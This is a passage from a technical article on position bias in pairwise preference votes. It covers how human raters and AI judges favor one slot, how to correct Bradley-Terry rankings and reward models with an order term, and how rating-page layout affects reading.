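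The software chose the order at random and waited until both suggestions were ready, so a faster model gained no advantage from its speed. When programmers accepted one of the two suggestions, they chose the top one 86% of the time, so moving a suggestion from the bottom to the top raised its chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points. In log-odds, the advantage of the top position is at least 1.8, nine times the invented effect used in the examples so far. It may be larger because differences in quality between the suggestions pull the share towards 50%.

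Chi and colleagues considered whether programmers were choosing the top suggestion by reflex, since Tab is the simpler keystroke. The median time to choose it was 6 seconds, which they took as a sign that the choice was not automatic. The median for the bottom suggestion was 9 seconds, and they inferred that programmers who chose it deliberated more between the two.

To check this, they measured how similar the two suggestions were, ignoring comments and excluding pairs that were identical or very different. Programmers who chose the bottom suggestion took longer when the two were more alike, as people would if they were looking for differences, but programmers who chose the top one did not.

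The similarity result casts doubt on the paper's remark that a median of 7 seconds over all votes suggests users considered both suggestions. Six seconds is long enough to read a few lines of code, decide they will do and press Tab without looking at the alternative. If most of the programmers who chose the top suggestion had compared the two, similar pairs should have slowed them down as well. It seems more likely that many of them accepted the first usable suggestion. Their votes would then mean that the top suggestion was good enough, and would carry no information about the bottom one.

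The 86% also combines several causes. The top suggestion came first in reading order, and its key, Tab, was easier to press and already familiar to programmers from accepting suggestions in other tools. Randomizing the order can't separate these causes, because Tab always accepted the top suggestion. Assigning Tab to the bottom suggestion for a random half of the users would show how much of the effect comes from the key.

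### Keeping only the votes for the second slot

Some of the same researchers later used these votes to test AI judges. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) kept only the votes in which the programmer had accepted the second suggestion. They reasoned that people might accept the first suggestion without properly looking at the second, whereas anyone who chose the second had probably seen both.

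That reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the filter selects on the outcome: whether a record stays in the data depends on the vote itself. Take two suggestions whose scores differ by 1 and a slot effect of 1.8, about what Copilot Arena found. The share of votes for the better suggestion depends heavily on which votes the analyst keeps:

| Votes counted | Share for the better suggestion |
|---|---|
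| Votes without any slot effect | 73% |
| All votes, in random order | 63% |
| Only votes for the first slot | 58% |
| Only votes for the second slot | 84% |

A vote for the second slot is stronger evidence of quality, because the suggestion won despite a disadvantage. But the filtered votes exaggerate how strongly programmers prefer the better suggestion. It receives 84% of these votes, which implies a score difference of 1.7, when the true difference is 1.

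The filter also changes whose preferences the data represent. It removes programmers who always press Tab and gives more weight to those who often choose the second suggestion. It discards about 86% of the votes, including many from people who read both suggestions and preferred the first.

After filtering, the second suggestion won in every pair, so these labels can't be used to measure a position effect. A judge that always answers "second" would agree with the programmers every time. To guard against this, Mittal and colleagues give each pair to the judges in both orders. In one of their two measures of accuracy, they discard the pairs on which a judge's verdict changed with the order. On the remaining pairs, the best of 13 judges, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the programmers 68% of the time.

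Constant labels are also a problem for statistical models, because a model with a constant term could predict every label without using anything about the code. An analyst therefore has to shuffle the stored order of the pairs or leave the constant out. Keeping all the votes and adding a term for the slot would avoid the selection, but this assumes the slot adds the same amount for everyone, which is doubtful if some programmers compare and others don't.

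### An early study with both orders

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, tested people as well as AI judges. They drew 15 pairs of AI answers for each of 25 questions and included each pair in both orders, so the 375 distinct pairs gave 750 comparisons. For each question, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged all 30 comparisons. The instructions told them to open System A's answer first, then System B's, and choose the one that better fitted the question and a reference answer.

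For each of the 75 workers, Koo and colleagues calculated the proportion of the 15 pairs on which the worker chose the same slot both times. They report an average of 0.20. A worker choosing at random would pick the first slot twice in about 25% of pairs and the second slot twice in another 25%, so Koo and colleagues compare each figure with a threshold of about 0.25. They conclude that people are biased, but less so than the AI judges on average.

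The 0.20 doesn't by itself show a position effect, because the evidence for one lies in the difference between the figures for the first and second slots. A note beside it says that the order column gives the "worst performance", which is apparently the larger of those two figures. (For Vicuna, the AI model in the next row, the column gives 0.32, its figure for the first slot, and not 0.17, its figure for the second.) The 75 workers judged 15 pairs each, or 1,125 in all. If they chose the first slot twice in 20% of the pairs and the second slot twice in 18%, McNemar's statistic is about 1.2, which is not statistically significant. If the second figure was 5%, the statistic is about 100.

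A position effect can also be present when the figure is below 0.25. In the same study, GPT-4 chose the first answer both times in 17% of pairs and the last in 6%. Both figures are well below what random choice would produce, but when order changed its verdict, GPT-4 favored the first position almost three to one. Comparison with random choice measures consistency, and a judge that is more consistent than chance can still favor one position.

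Carry-over may also have lowered the figure, because each worker saw all 15 pairs and their reversals in one task about a single question. The study is best read as evidence that these workers were not choosing at random.

### What raters say about their choices

People are poor at recognizing whether order influenced their choices, so asking raters can't replace these measurements, even though it would be cheaper. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

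With identical stockings, position could only break a tie, and nobody ended up with a worse pair. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish this from distortion, in which order makes someone choose an option they would otherwise have rejected. Suppose an option worth 5.0 competes with one worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Whichever option comes first then wins, which looks like indifference even though the person prefers the 5.1 option. Yin and colleagues revealed such preferences in AI models by adding randomness to the answers and asking many times. Researchers can't get fresh answers by repeatedly asking one person the same question, but differences between raters can serve a similar purpose. If many people judge a pair in both orders and one response wins clearly more often overall, the raters were not simply breaking a tie.

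Wu's own experiment suggests that raters' written reasons are no better as a check. Fifty participants chose between two AI responses shown side by side, then explained their choices on a separate page. In four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants didn't notice the swap in 91% of those trials, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. Wu was testing whether people recognize their own choices and did not measure the position effect, but a project that relies on raters' explanations to detect an influence of order will probably miss it.

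### How size and direction vary with the task

AI judges have position effects too, and researchers have measured them far more often, because a model can judge thousands of pairs twice without remembering any of them. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, AI judges chose the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second for 4.2%, an imbalance of about 11 points. Wedgwood and colleagues found that three newer models favored the second response instead, with GPT-5.1 choosing it 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that when AI models chose between texts, order determined the choice for 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Copilot Arena's 72-point difference is much larger than the imbalances in the first two papers, but it comes from a single interface with two unequal keys,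 so it can't establish that people are more susceptible than AI judges.

Human results also differ in direction. Programmers using Copilot Arena favored the suggestion they saw first, while Nisbett and Wilson's participants favored the stockings on the far right. Raters in Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly's study, who received two responses one after the other, tended to favor the later one. The tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the change in direction to any single difference. Still, a rater who can stop at the first acceptable option has a reason to favor it, while one who must go through both may remember the last one better.

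The position effect also depends on how close the responses are in quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the position effect in GPT-4's verdicts was more noticeable between models of similar ability and could almost disappear when one was much better. This is partly because even a constant position effect on scores changes fewer verdicts when the scores are far apart. If an arena's top models are nearly equal, the effect should therefore be larger in votes between them than in its votes as a whole. The same paper also found a more noticeable effect on open questions, such as writing tasks.

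The position effect can change with the question the judge is asked, even when the texts stay the same. *PRIMEAPE* reports a position score for each criterion, with positive numbers favoring the first slot. The scores ranged from 0.06 for naturalness to 0.20 for relevance. A project that collects separate human votes on accuracy, style and overall quality should also calculate the first slot's share of votes for each question.

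The direction of the position effect may depend on the quality of the options. Yin and colleagues asked three small, older models to choose between résumés and between paint colors for a child's room. The models tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. Yin and colleagues know of no report of this pattern in people. If human raters did the same, a dataset with equal numbers of good and poor pairs could have a first-slot share near 50% even though order affected the votes on both kinds. Calculating the share separately for good and poor pairs would reveal the effect, provided the analyst judges quality from something other than the same votes.

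## Correcting model rankings and reward models for order

Randomizing the order of responses keeps a position effect from favoring any one model, but the effect remains in the votes and makes models look more alike than raters find them. An analyst who recorded each response's position can correct a ranking by adding one position parameter to the Bradley-Terry model. How well this works depends on why raters favored a position. Reward models need separate treatment because most of them don't take position as an input.

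### Why averaging over both orders shrinks score differences

Let d be model a's score minus model b's, and let β be the amount slot 1 adds to a response's log-odds of winning. Model a's log-odds of winning are d + β in slot 1 and d − β in slot 2. Take d = 1 and β = 1.8, which is roughly the slot effect in Copilot Arena, where programmers chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. Model a then wins 94.3% of the time in slot 1 and 31.0% in slot 2, or 62.6% overall if it appears equally often in each. The log-odds of 62.6% are 0.52, about half the true difference.

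Without a slot effect, *a* would win 73.1% of the time. Slot 1 raises that by 21 points and slot 2 lowers it by 42, because a high win rate has less room to rise than to fall, so the average of the two is below 73.1%. The table gives the log-odds of the averaged win rate for several true differences.

| True difference in scores | With a slot effect of 0.5 | With a slot effect of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
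| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 1.99 |

The better model stays ahead in every row. A slot effect of 0.5 barely shrinks the measured differences, but an effect of 1.8 shrinks them by half for close pairs and by a third for lopsided pairs. Because the shrinkage is uneven, the Bradley-Terry model no longer fits exactly. If three models are spaced 1 apart, the neighbors appear to differ by 0.52 and the outer two by 1.17. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the outer difference must equal the sum of the two neighboring differences, which is only 1.04 here, so the fitted scores are a compromise between these values.

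Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive an approximation for closely matched pairs in *OSCAR*. The averaged log-odds are about 1 − D² times the true difference, where D is the first slot's share of votes minus the second slot's when the responses are equally good. An 86% share for the first slot gives D = 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 and a factor of 0.48, while a 55% share gives D = 0.10 and a factor of 0.99. The factor is smaller when the slot effect is strong because a small advantage in quality changes a vote probability p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when an evenly matched pair splits the votes equally, but only 0.12 when the slot effect moves the split to 86% and 14%.

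Liu and colleagues tested the formula on AI judges. They gave each judge a sensitivity, a number that multiplies the difference in scores and measures how strongly the judge's choices respond to quality. They estimated the slot effects on one set of questions, then estimated each judge's sensitivity on another set, with and without those effects. Across 15 judges, the ratio of the two sensitivities closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Including the slot effects raised the estimated sensitivity of one judge, Llama-4-Scout, from 0.36 to 0.67.

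Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because it produces the same average as randomizing the order. In Liu and colleagues' data, averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of its estimated sensitivity in a statistical model that included the slot. Most judges lost much less, and the median judge kept 93%. The experiment covered only AI judges, but the same arithmetic should hold for people to the extent that the slot adds a constant amount to their log-odds.

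Shrinkage rarely matters to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better. It matters more when people read scores as win rates or compare the gap between two models across sites. If the sites have different slot effects, the same two models can look twice as far apart on one as on the other.

Order bias also matters when a project weights raters by how well their choices track the fitted scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a judge that picked the first response in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs, ranked 17th of 18 in sensitivity. That low rank is fair if the judge's choices barely depend on what the responses say. But Mixtral-8x7B moved from 19th to 15th of 20 once the statistical model accounted for position, so its position bias had hidden some ability to tell good responses from bad ones. According to Liu and colleagues, Bugakova and colleagues found a similar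 problem in 2019: a standard method for weighting crowd workers could treat biased ones as if they answered at random. A project that drops its least consistent raters may be dropping people who read carefully but favour one position.

### Adding a term for the slot

Davidson and Beaver published the standard correction in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain it with taste tests, where people may prefer a sample simply because they try it first, and with home advantage in sport. The correction multiplies the strength of whichever competitor comes first by a number γ:

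P(a wins when a comes first) = γp_a / (γp_a + p_b)

If γ is 1, order has no effect. With scores instead of strengths, the formula becomes σ(r_a − r_b + β), where β is the natural logarithm of γ. A β of 1.8 corresponds to a γ of about 6, so being shown first helps a response as much as multiplying its strength by six.

The fitting procedure sets the scores so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, as it does without the order term. It also sets γ so that the first slot's expected number of wins, over all comparisons, equals its actual number.

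Most analysts fit the model by logistic regression. Each comparison is a row, and each model has a column containing 1 if the model was in slot 1, −1 if it was in slot 2 and 0 otherwise. The outcome is 1 if slot 1 won. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) notes that the order term is then the intercept, a constant that the regression adds to every row. The R package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) includes the same term as "home advantage".

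The rows have to keep the slots that raters saw, because listing the winner first in every row erases the information needed to estimate the intercept. Analysts should also check how their software defines the order effect. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, writes the order term as α/2, so α is twice β and equals the whole change in log-odds when a response moves from slot 2 to slot 1.

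For a single pair of models with many votes in each order, an analyst can make the correction by hand by averaging the log-odds instead of the percentages. In the example above, 94.3% and 31.0% have log-odds of 2.8 and −0.8, which average to 1, the true difference. This doesn't work if one model won every vote in one of the orders, because the log-odds are then infinite.

An order term also corrects for unbalanced orders. If one model came first too often, the regression attributes its extra wins to the slot. Liu and colleagues prove that when the slot effect is small, leaving the term out causes an error proportional to the slot effect if the orders are unbalanced, but only to its square if they are balanced.

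Arenas often adjust their rankings for features of the text but not for the order in which responses appear. Chi and colleagues coded the top suggestion as 1 and the bottom one as −1, but their regression had "no intercept term" and therefore no term for order. They also fit a version that adjusted for response length and speed, which left the main tiers of the ranking unchanged. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, controls for length and formatting but also has no term for order.

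That choice of controls is odd, because the effect of a randomized slot is easier to isolate than the effect of length. With Liu and colleagues' AI judges, adding the slot to the model reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23% across four datasets, while adding length reduced it by at most 1%. The relative effects could differ for human raters, but an analyst with logged slots can check by adding one column for slot.

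Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomized the presentation order in *LLMAdBench* and also modelled its effect. They collected 18,576 human judgments about where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. They asked six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly, and fitted a separate model with its own order term for each question, so that the position effect could differ between questions.

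#### When slots and scores can't be separated

Suppose a team compares every new model with the same baseline and always shows the baseline first. If the baseline wins more often than expected, its score may be high, or slot 1 may have an advantage, β. Raising the baseline's score by 0.5 and lowering β by 0.5 gives the same predictions, so the team can't separate the two explanations by collecting more votes in this order. The differences between the new models' scores are still valid, because each model faced the baseline from the same slot.

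*DIAL* (2026) gives the general condition. The order effect can't be separated from the scores if some set of scores would, on its own, give the first slot the same advantage in every comparison. Showing each pair in both orders rules this out, but it isn't necessary. If raters see a before b, b before c and c before a, the three differences in scores cancel, so the log-odds of the three first-slot wins add up to three times the order effect, β. These three comparisons can't also test whether β is the same for all three pairs, so random order is still the better plan.

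#### Letting the slot effect vary

Glickman questions the assumption of a constant order effect in chess, where White moves first. In 11,802 decisive games between masters, White's advantage seemed to grow slightly with the strength of the two players, although Glickman calls this evidence less conclusive than similar evidence about draws. In his model, White's advantage is a constant plus a term proportional to the players' average strength. Raters who stop at the first good response would produce a similar pattern, since being shown first would help a response more when both are good.

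Butler and Whelan describe a more flexible version that gives each competitor one strength at home and another away. For language models, this would allow some to gain more than others from coming first. Ranking ten models would then require estimating 20 numbers instead of 11. Butler and Whelan say that a single order effect often fits the data, but perhaps only because there is too little data to show otherwise.

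The slot effect can also vary by rater, just as Liu and colleagues estimate one for each AI judge. If a rater chose slot 1 in all 30 comparisons, the best-fitting slot effect is infinite, so those votes have no influence on the models' scores. This seems right, since the rater may never have looked at slot 2. A penalty on extreme values keeps the estimates finite.

### A constant push or an unread response

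An order term assumes that every rater weighs both responses and gives a constant bonus to one slot. Raters might instead choose the first response without reading the other. Suppose this happens in a share q of the votes, and that order has no influence on the rest. Then

P(a wins when a comes first) = q + (1 − q) × σ(d)

P(a wins when a comes second) = (1 − q) × σ(d)

An 86% share for slot 1 requires q = 0.72, because the unread votes contribute 72% and slot 1 gets half of the remaining 28%. A constant push of 1.8 also gives slot 1 an 86% share when the responses are equally good. The two explanations only come apart when one response is clearly better:

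| True difference in scores | Slot 1's share with a constant push | Slot 1's share if 72% leave slot 2 unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 1 | 82% | 86% |
| 3 | 61% | 86% |

Votes on a single pair of models can't show whether raters have a constant push toward slot 1 or mostly leave slot 2 unread, because each explanation has two unknowns that can be adjusted to fit the two percentages from the votes. A project could test the explanations by planting poor responses in slot 1. A planted response that scores 3 below its rival should win 23% of the time under a constant push and 73% of the time if most raters leave slot 2 unread.

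Real raters may do something in between. A programmer who reads only the top suggestion will still notice if it is nonsense and then look at the other one. Slot 1 would then get a large share of the choices when both suggestions are usable, but not when the top one is broken.

A correction that assumes the wrong cause of the order effect leaves much of the error in place. Suppose the true difference is 1 and 72% of votes go to slot 1 because the rater ignores slot 2. Model a then wins 92.5% of the time from slot 1 and 20.5% from slot 2. An analyst who ignores order estimates a difference of 0.26. Adding an order term raises the estimate to 0.58, which is still far too low.

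Bugakova and colleagues' model for crowd workers, factorBT, is closer to the unread-response explanation. Liu and colleagues describe it as mixing preferences that follow quality with preferences that follow some other feature. If that feature is the slot a response appears in, some votes would reflect only position and the rest only the responses.

### Recalculating the gap in Copilot Arena

The ranking from Chi and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could matter. Their best model, DeepSeek Coder, scored 0.07 and their worst, GPT-4o mini, scored −0.15, a difference of 0.22. The figures below are an illustrative recalculation that Chi and colleagues did not publish. It assumes that people choose the first of two equally good suggestions 86% of the time, and that the same explanation applies to every vote.

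| Assumption | Difference between best and worst | Best model's win rate over the worst |
|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 0.22 | 55% |
| Constant push | 0.45 | 61% |
| Second suggestion often unread | 0.83 | 70% |

Dividing 0.22 by the small-gap factors of 0.48 and 0.28 gives 0.46 and 0.79, which are close enough for a quick check. The factor of 0.28 is the share of votes in which the programmer read both suggestions.

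The models' ranking stays the same under all three assumptions, but a 55% win rate suggests that the choice of model hardly matters, while many programmers would notice the difference at 70%. Chi and colleagues' timing data suggest that many programmers didn't compare the suggestions, so 0.45 may well be too low. Adding an order term alone wouldn't reveal this, since the estimate would be only about 0.48 even if the true difference were 0.83.

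### How many votes a position effect costs

Correcting for order can recover the size of the difference between two models, but the estimate is still less precise than it would have been without a position effect. For example, if two models are nearly equal, 1,000 votes might be just enough to tell them apart when position has no effect. If a constant position effect gives the response in slot 1 an 86% share of the votes, 1,000 votes would no longer be enough, even after the correction.

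An analyst who ignores order sees a difference only 0.48 times as large as it would be without an order effect. The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the analyst needs 1 / 0.48², or about 4.3 times as many. Including an order term lowers this to about 2.1 times as many, because knowing that slot 1 usually wins makes most votes predictable and leaves less unexplained variation. The variance of a vote around its expected value is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12, compared with 0.25 for an even chance, a ratio of about 2.1.

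By this estimate, Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes separate close models about as well as 2,700 votes from a page with no position effect. Adding an order term to the analysis would raise that equivalent to about 5,600 votes. If the position effect comes from unread suggestions, the page needs about 13 times as many votes as one with no position effect when the analyst ignores order, and 6 times as many with the right statistical model. If the first slot wins 55% of votes and the push toward it is constant, the page needs only 1% or 2% more votes, so an order term is useful mainly as a check.

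### Reward models that score one response at a time

A standard reward model scores each response separately and isn't given its position, so it can't learn to favor a position directly. It can still learn to give higher scores to the kinds of text that tended to appear in the position raters favored.

Suppose appearing first adds 0.2 to a response's log-odds of winning, and responses with bullet points come first in 80% of their comparisons with plain ones of equal quality. This could happen if one language model often uses bullet points and a script always lists its responses first. Responses with bullet points then win 53% of those comparisons, and the reward model learns to give them a bonus of about 0.12. A developer who uses that reward model to train a chatbot will get more bullet points, although raters had no preference for them. With random order, responses with bullet points come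 first half the time, and the bonus disappears.

The position effect then acts as noise in the labels. If position shifts preferences by a constant amount, most of that noise affects pairs of similar quality. If some raters don't read the response in slot 2, it also affects pairs where one response is clearly better, because a rater can choose a much worse response without seeing the better one.

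This noise shrinks the score differences that the reward model learns, as it does in a model ranking. Shrinking them all by the same proportion wouldn't affect picking the highest-scoring of several responses, which depends only on the order of their scores. But noisy labels also make that order less reliable.

The order term can go into the training of a reward model too. The penalty for each record becomes

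−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + βs)

where s is 1 if the rater saw the chosen response in slot 1 and −1 if it was in slot 2. The developer can estimate β from the votes beforehand, and leaves it out when the reward model scores new responses. With β = 1.8 and two responses that currently have equal scores, a vote for slot 2 changes the scores about six times as much as a vote for slot 1. Votes for slot 2 therefore count for more, as they should, and the developer doesn't have to discard the others. The correction works only if the project recorded the slots.

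### Judges that read both responses

Some reward models read two responses together and pick the better one. They can learn a position effect directly because their input shows the order of the responses. Wang and colleagues trained a judge of this kind for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. It read a prompt followed by Response 1 and Response 2, then wrote a justification and a verdict. Human annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, so a judge could predict the labels slightly better by favoring Response 2.

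The usual remedy is swap augmentation, in which the developer adds a copy of every record with the two responses exchanged and the label changed to match. Each response then wins equally often from both slots, so training does not reward the judge for favoring either slot.

Adding a copy of the record with the responses swapped doesn't correct the human label, because the swap happens after the vote. If a rater chose the vague explanation of the blue sky only because it came first, both the original record and the copy contain that mistake. Unlike copying the record, showing the pair to another person in the reverse order would provide new evidence about the responses.

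Augmentation can even make a position effect harder to remove. If human raters always saw one model's responses first, a judge trained on the original order might learn to associate the extra wins with position. After augmentation, that model's responses win more often in both positions, so the judge can only learn to associate the extra wins with the text.

If the human raters saw the responses in random order, the developer can instead train the judge on the order the raters saw and remove the slot effect afterwards. Ideally, the judge's log-odds for a would then be d + β with a first and d − β with a second, and averaging the two would give d, whereas a judge trained on augmented data learns a shrunken version of d. However, each comparison takes two runs, and the judge may have other position biases from before this training that averaging doesn't fully remove.

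Wang and colleagues tested augmentation by training the same judge without the swapped copies. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons with known answers, the score fell from 88.1 to 86.8. They suggest that the copies probably helped by reducing position bias, but the result is weak evidence for that, because the copies also doubled the number of training examples and the paper gives no separate scores for the two orders. Almost all of the benefit came from the category of difficult chat questions, where the judge scored 82.2 with the copies and 76.1 without them. In ordinary chat and in reasoning, it did slightly better without them.

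In the same experiments, reward models that scored each response separately reached 91.5 to 94.1, while no version of the two-response judge got above 90.0. Separate scoring also needs no augmentation, because swapping the responses doesn't change either score. A developer who doesn't need written justifications therefore has little reason to train a judge that reads both responses together.

### How much label noise a reward model can absorb

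In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu measured the damage from noisy labels by reversing some of the labels in 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Wu reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels, trained reward models on the result and tested them on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels. The reward models were based on DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion.

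| Labels reversed at random | Accuracy lost by the DeBERTa model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points |

Accuracy only counts how often the reward model scores the chosen response higher. The average margin between the two scores fell much faster than accuracy did. It halved when Wu reversed 16.3% of the labels for the DeBERTa model and 32.6% for the Gemma model. HH-RLHF already contains errors, perhaps 10% to 15% by Wu's estimate, so the true noise levels were higher.

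A position effect can be expressed as an equivalent share of reversed labels. If the order is random and some raters never read slot 2, their votes are random with respect to the text. The equivalent share is then slot 1's share minus 50%, which is 5% of labels for a 55% share and 36% for Copilot Arena's 86%. If the effect is instead a constant push toward slot 1, the equivalent shares for close pairs are 0.5% and 26%. Based on Wu's results, a random-order position effect of ordinary size should lower accuracy by less than a point. One as large as Copilot Arena's could cut the margin by half or more.

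Noise also changed which features the reward models responded to. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. When labels are less informative about quality, training apparently relies more on simpler features that still weakly predict the labels. A strong position effect could therefore make a reward model favor long responses, even if length is unrelated to presentation order.

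It also mattered which pairs were mislabeled. Wu compared reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins and on the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the reward models largely intact, but when the close pairs were reversed, the models learned almost nothing. With the close pairs reversed, the DeBERTa model disagreed with the version trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were reversed and 20% when a random 30% were.

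If order pushes raters toward one position with constant strength, it also changes labels mainly on close pairs, but comparing this with Wu's experiment exaggerates the danger. Wu reversed every label in the selected group, which teaches a reward model the opposite of what raters preferred. When order is randomized, position effects at worst make the labels on close pairs random, and a reward model learns very little from random labels.

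Wu could measure the damage because the test labels were unaltered. In most projects, the test labels come from the same page as the training labels and contain the same position effect. In the earlier example with a slot effect of 1.8, even a perfect reward model would agree with only 63% of the test labels instead of 73%. If one kind of response usually came first, a reward model would also score higher on the test for having learned to prefer that kind. A small test set in which different raters judge each pair in both orders would remove that advantage.

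## Arranging and timing the two responses on the screen

An order term can correct for a constant bias toward one position, but it can't recover which response a rater would have preferred if they had read both. Layout affects how many raters read both responses and how much they have to remember while comparing them. The usual choices are to put the responses side by side, stack them, or show them one after the other.

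Few experiments have shown people the same language model responses in different layouts. Shi (2026) writes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* that alignment researchers usually treat the interface as an implementation detail. Shi lists the design choices of six feedback interfaces in a table but doesn't test the interfaces against each other. Most of the evidence comes from studies that recorded how people read within a single layout, so any ranking of layouts is partly guesswork.

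### Side by side, stacked or one after the other

A side-by-side page shows the start of both responses at once, so the rater can compare them without remembering much. But the columns are narrow, and long responses need more scrolling.

Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to track where paid online workers looked while they questioned chatbots. In 695 tasks, the workers compared two responses side by side, each from a randomly chosen model. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right response and the top middle of the left one. They also got through the left response faster, but this may only be because they started there, since the analysis follows their progress over the whole session. The evidence about which words they looked at is weak because webcam tracking is imprecise and its errors may differ between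 the two halves of a screen.

Uneven reading doesn't have to produce a position effect. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues found that raters favored neither side of a side-by-side page. They showed each of 1,000 pairs to three people, put the responses on random sides, and blurred all the text except where the reader's mouse pointed. Their test statistic (χ² = 0.29) implies that over nearly 3,000 votes, one side's share was about half a percentage point from 50%. This is good evidence against a large position effect on their page. However, ordinary pages don't make people uncover the text with a mouse, and doing so may slow readers enough to even out their attention.

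In 54% of trials in the same recordings, raters returned to the prompt or to a response after leaving it. They reread the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%.

Showing the responses one after the other, with no way back, makes the rater open both but judge the first from memory. That probably favors the later response, as in Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly's study. A button that returns to the first response would reduce the load on memory.

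Looking back may not improve the labels. In de Langis and colleagues' data, people who agreed with each other reread more often, but people who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. Hard pairs could easily cause both the switching and the disagreement.

Stacking gives each response the full width of the page, which helps with code and tables. But people read the top response first, and a long one can push the other off the screen. Both effects probably favor the top response, which got 86% of the votes in Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues modelled Copilot Arena's stacked layout on Git Diff, a tool that shows old and new code one above the other. An ordinary editor shows a suggestion in gray after the code already on the line. Pilot tests indicated that doing this for only the top suggestion would confuse people, so the software repeated the first line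 in gray to make the two suggestions look alike.

Showing the two responses side by side seems the best default for most text, because raters don't have to remember much and have no obvious place to stop after the first response. A team with enough raters could test this by assigning them to layouts at random.

### Scrolling, cut-off text and Markdown

Raters often don't reach the end of a response. In de Langis and colleagues' study, skipped words clustered near the end, and raters skipped more words in the response they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). They may have stopped reading because they had already decided, or they may have rejected some responses without reaching the best part. Either way, raters can easily miss a mistake in the last paragraph.

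Fixed-height boxes hide part of a long response until the rater scrolls. If a box shows 150 words, a rater can see all of a 140-word response without scrolling but only half of a 300-word one. Boxes that grow with the text avoid this when the responses are side by side. In a stacked layout, however, a long upper response pushes the lower one further down the screen.

Some designs cut the text instead. Copilot Arena limited each suggestion to 20 lines by default, though users could change the limit. A vote on two shortened texts is a valid comparison of what the rater saw, but the project has to store the shortened versions, or a reward model will learn from lines that no rater read. Copilot Arena also showed a single suggestion when the two were identical or one was empty. Accepting a lone suggestion isn't a comparison, so a project that copies this design should keep those acceptances out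 of its preference data.

Logging how far each rater scrolled is easy and shows when someone can't have seen the end of a response. Such logs can also help predict the vote. Chang and colleagues correctly predicted which response a worker preferred 55% of the time from the text alone, and 64% of the time after adding mouse and gaze data. Mouse data helped most with longer responses, since people had to move the pointer into the box to scroll. But raters can scroll without reading, and a short response needs no scrolling. Discarding every vote in which the rater read less of one response would also be a mistake, because people read less of a response once they have decided against it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response.

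Whether the screen renders formatting can also affect which response raters prefer. Many language models write in Markdown, which uses characters such as asterisks and number signs to mark bold type, lists and headings. If the screen shows the raw Markdown, a heavily formatted response is full of stray symbols, and an unformatted one may look better.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking of chat models on a site that rendered Markdown. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, didn't use Markdown consistently, and both tended to rank low. Adjusting for the amount of Markdown moved o3 from 9th to 5th and raised o4-mini's score, though o4-mini stayed in 12th place. The adjustment can't show how much of this comes from the display, because responses with little formatting may differ in other ways too. Randomizing the display would settle that. If a chat product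 renders Markdown, the rating page should too.

### Splitting responses into claims

The closest thing to a layout experiment with fixed texts is a test of DxHF, an interface that breaks each response into short claims. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025, *DxHF*) designed it for long texts, where raters have to find the matching parts of two responses and compare them mentally. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims with one piece of information each. The Rayleigh response, for instance, might become "Rayleigh scattering makes the sky blue" and "the atmosphere scatters shorter wavelengths more". A second model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in lighter gray. Lines labeled with keywords connect similar claims across the two responses. Raters can still read the original texts beside the claims.

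Shi and colleagues had 160 people each judge five pairs of responses with the DxHF interface and five with an ordinary page, and counterbalanced which came first. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the dataset's label. People matched the label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary page (p = 0.03). They took an average of 18 seconds longer per pair with DxHF.

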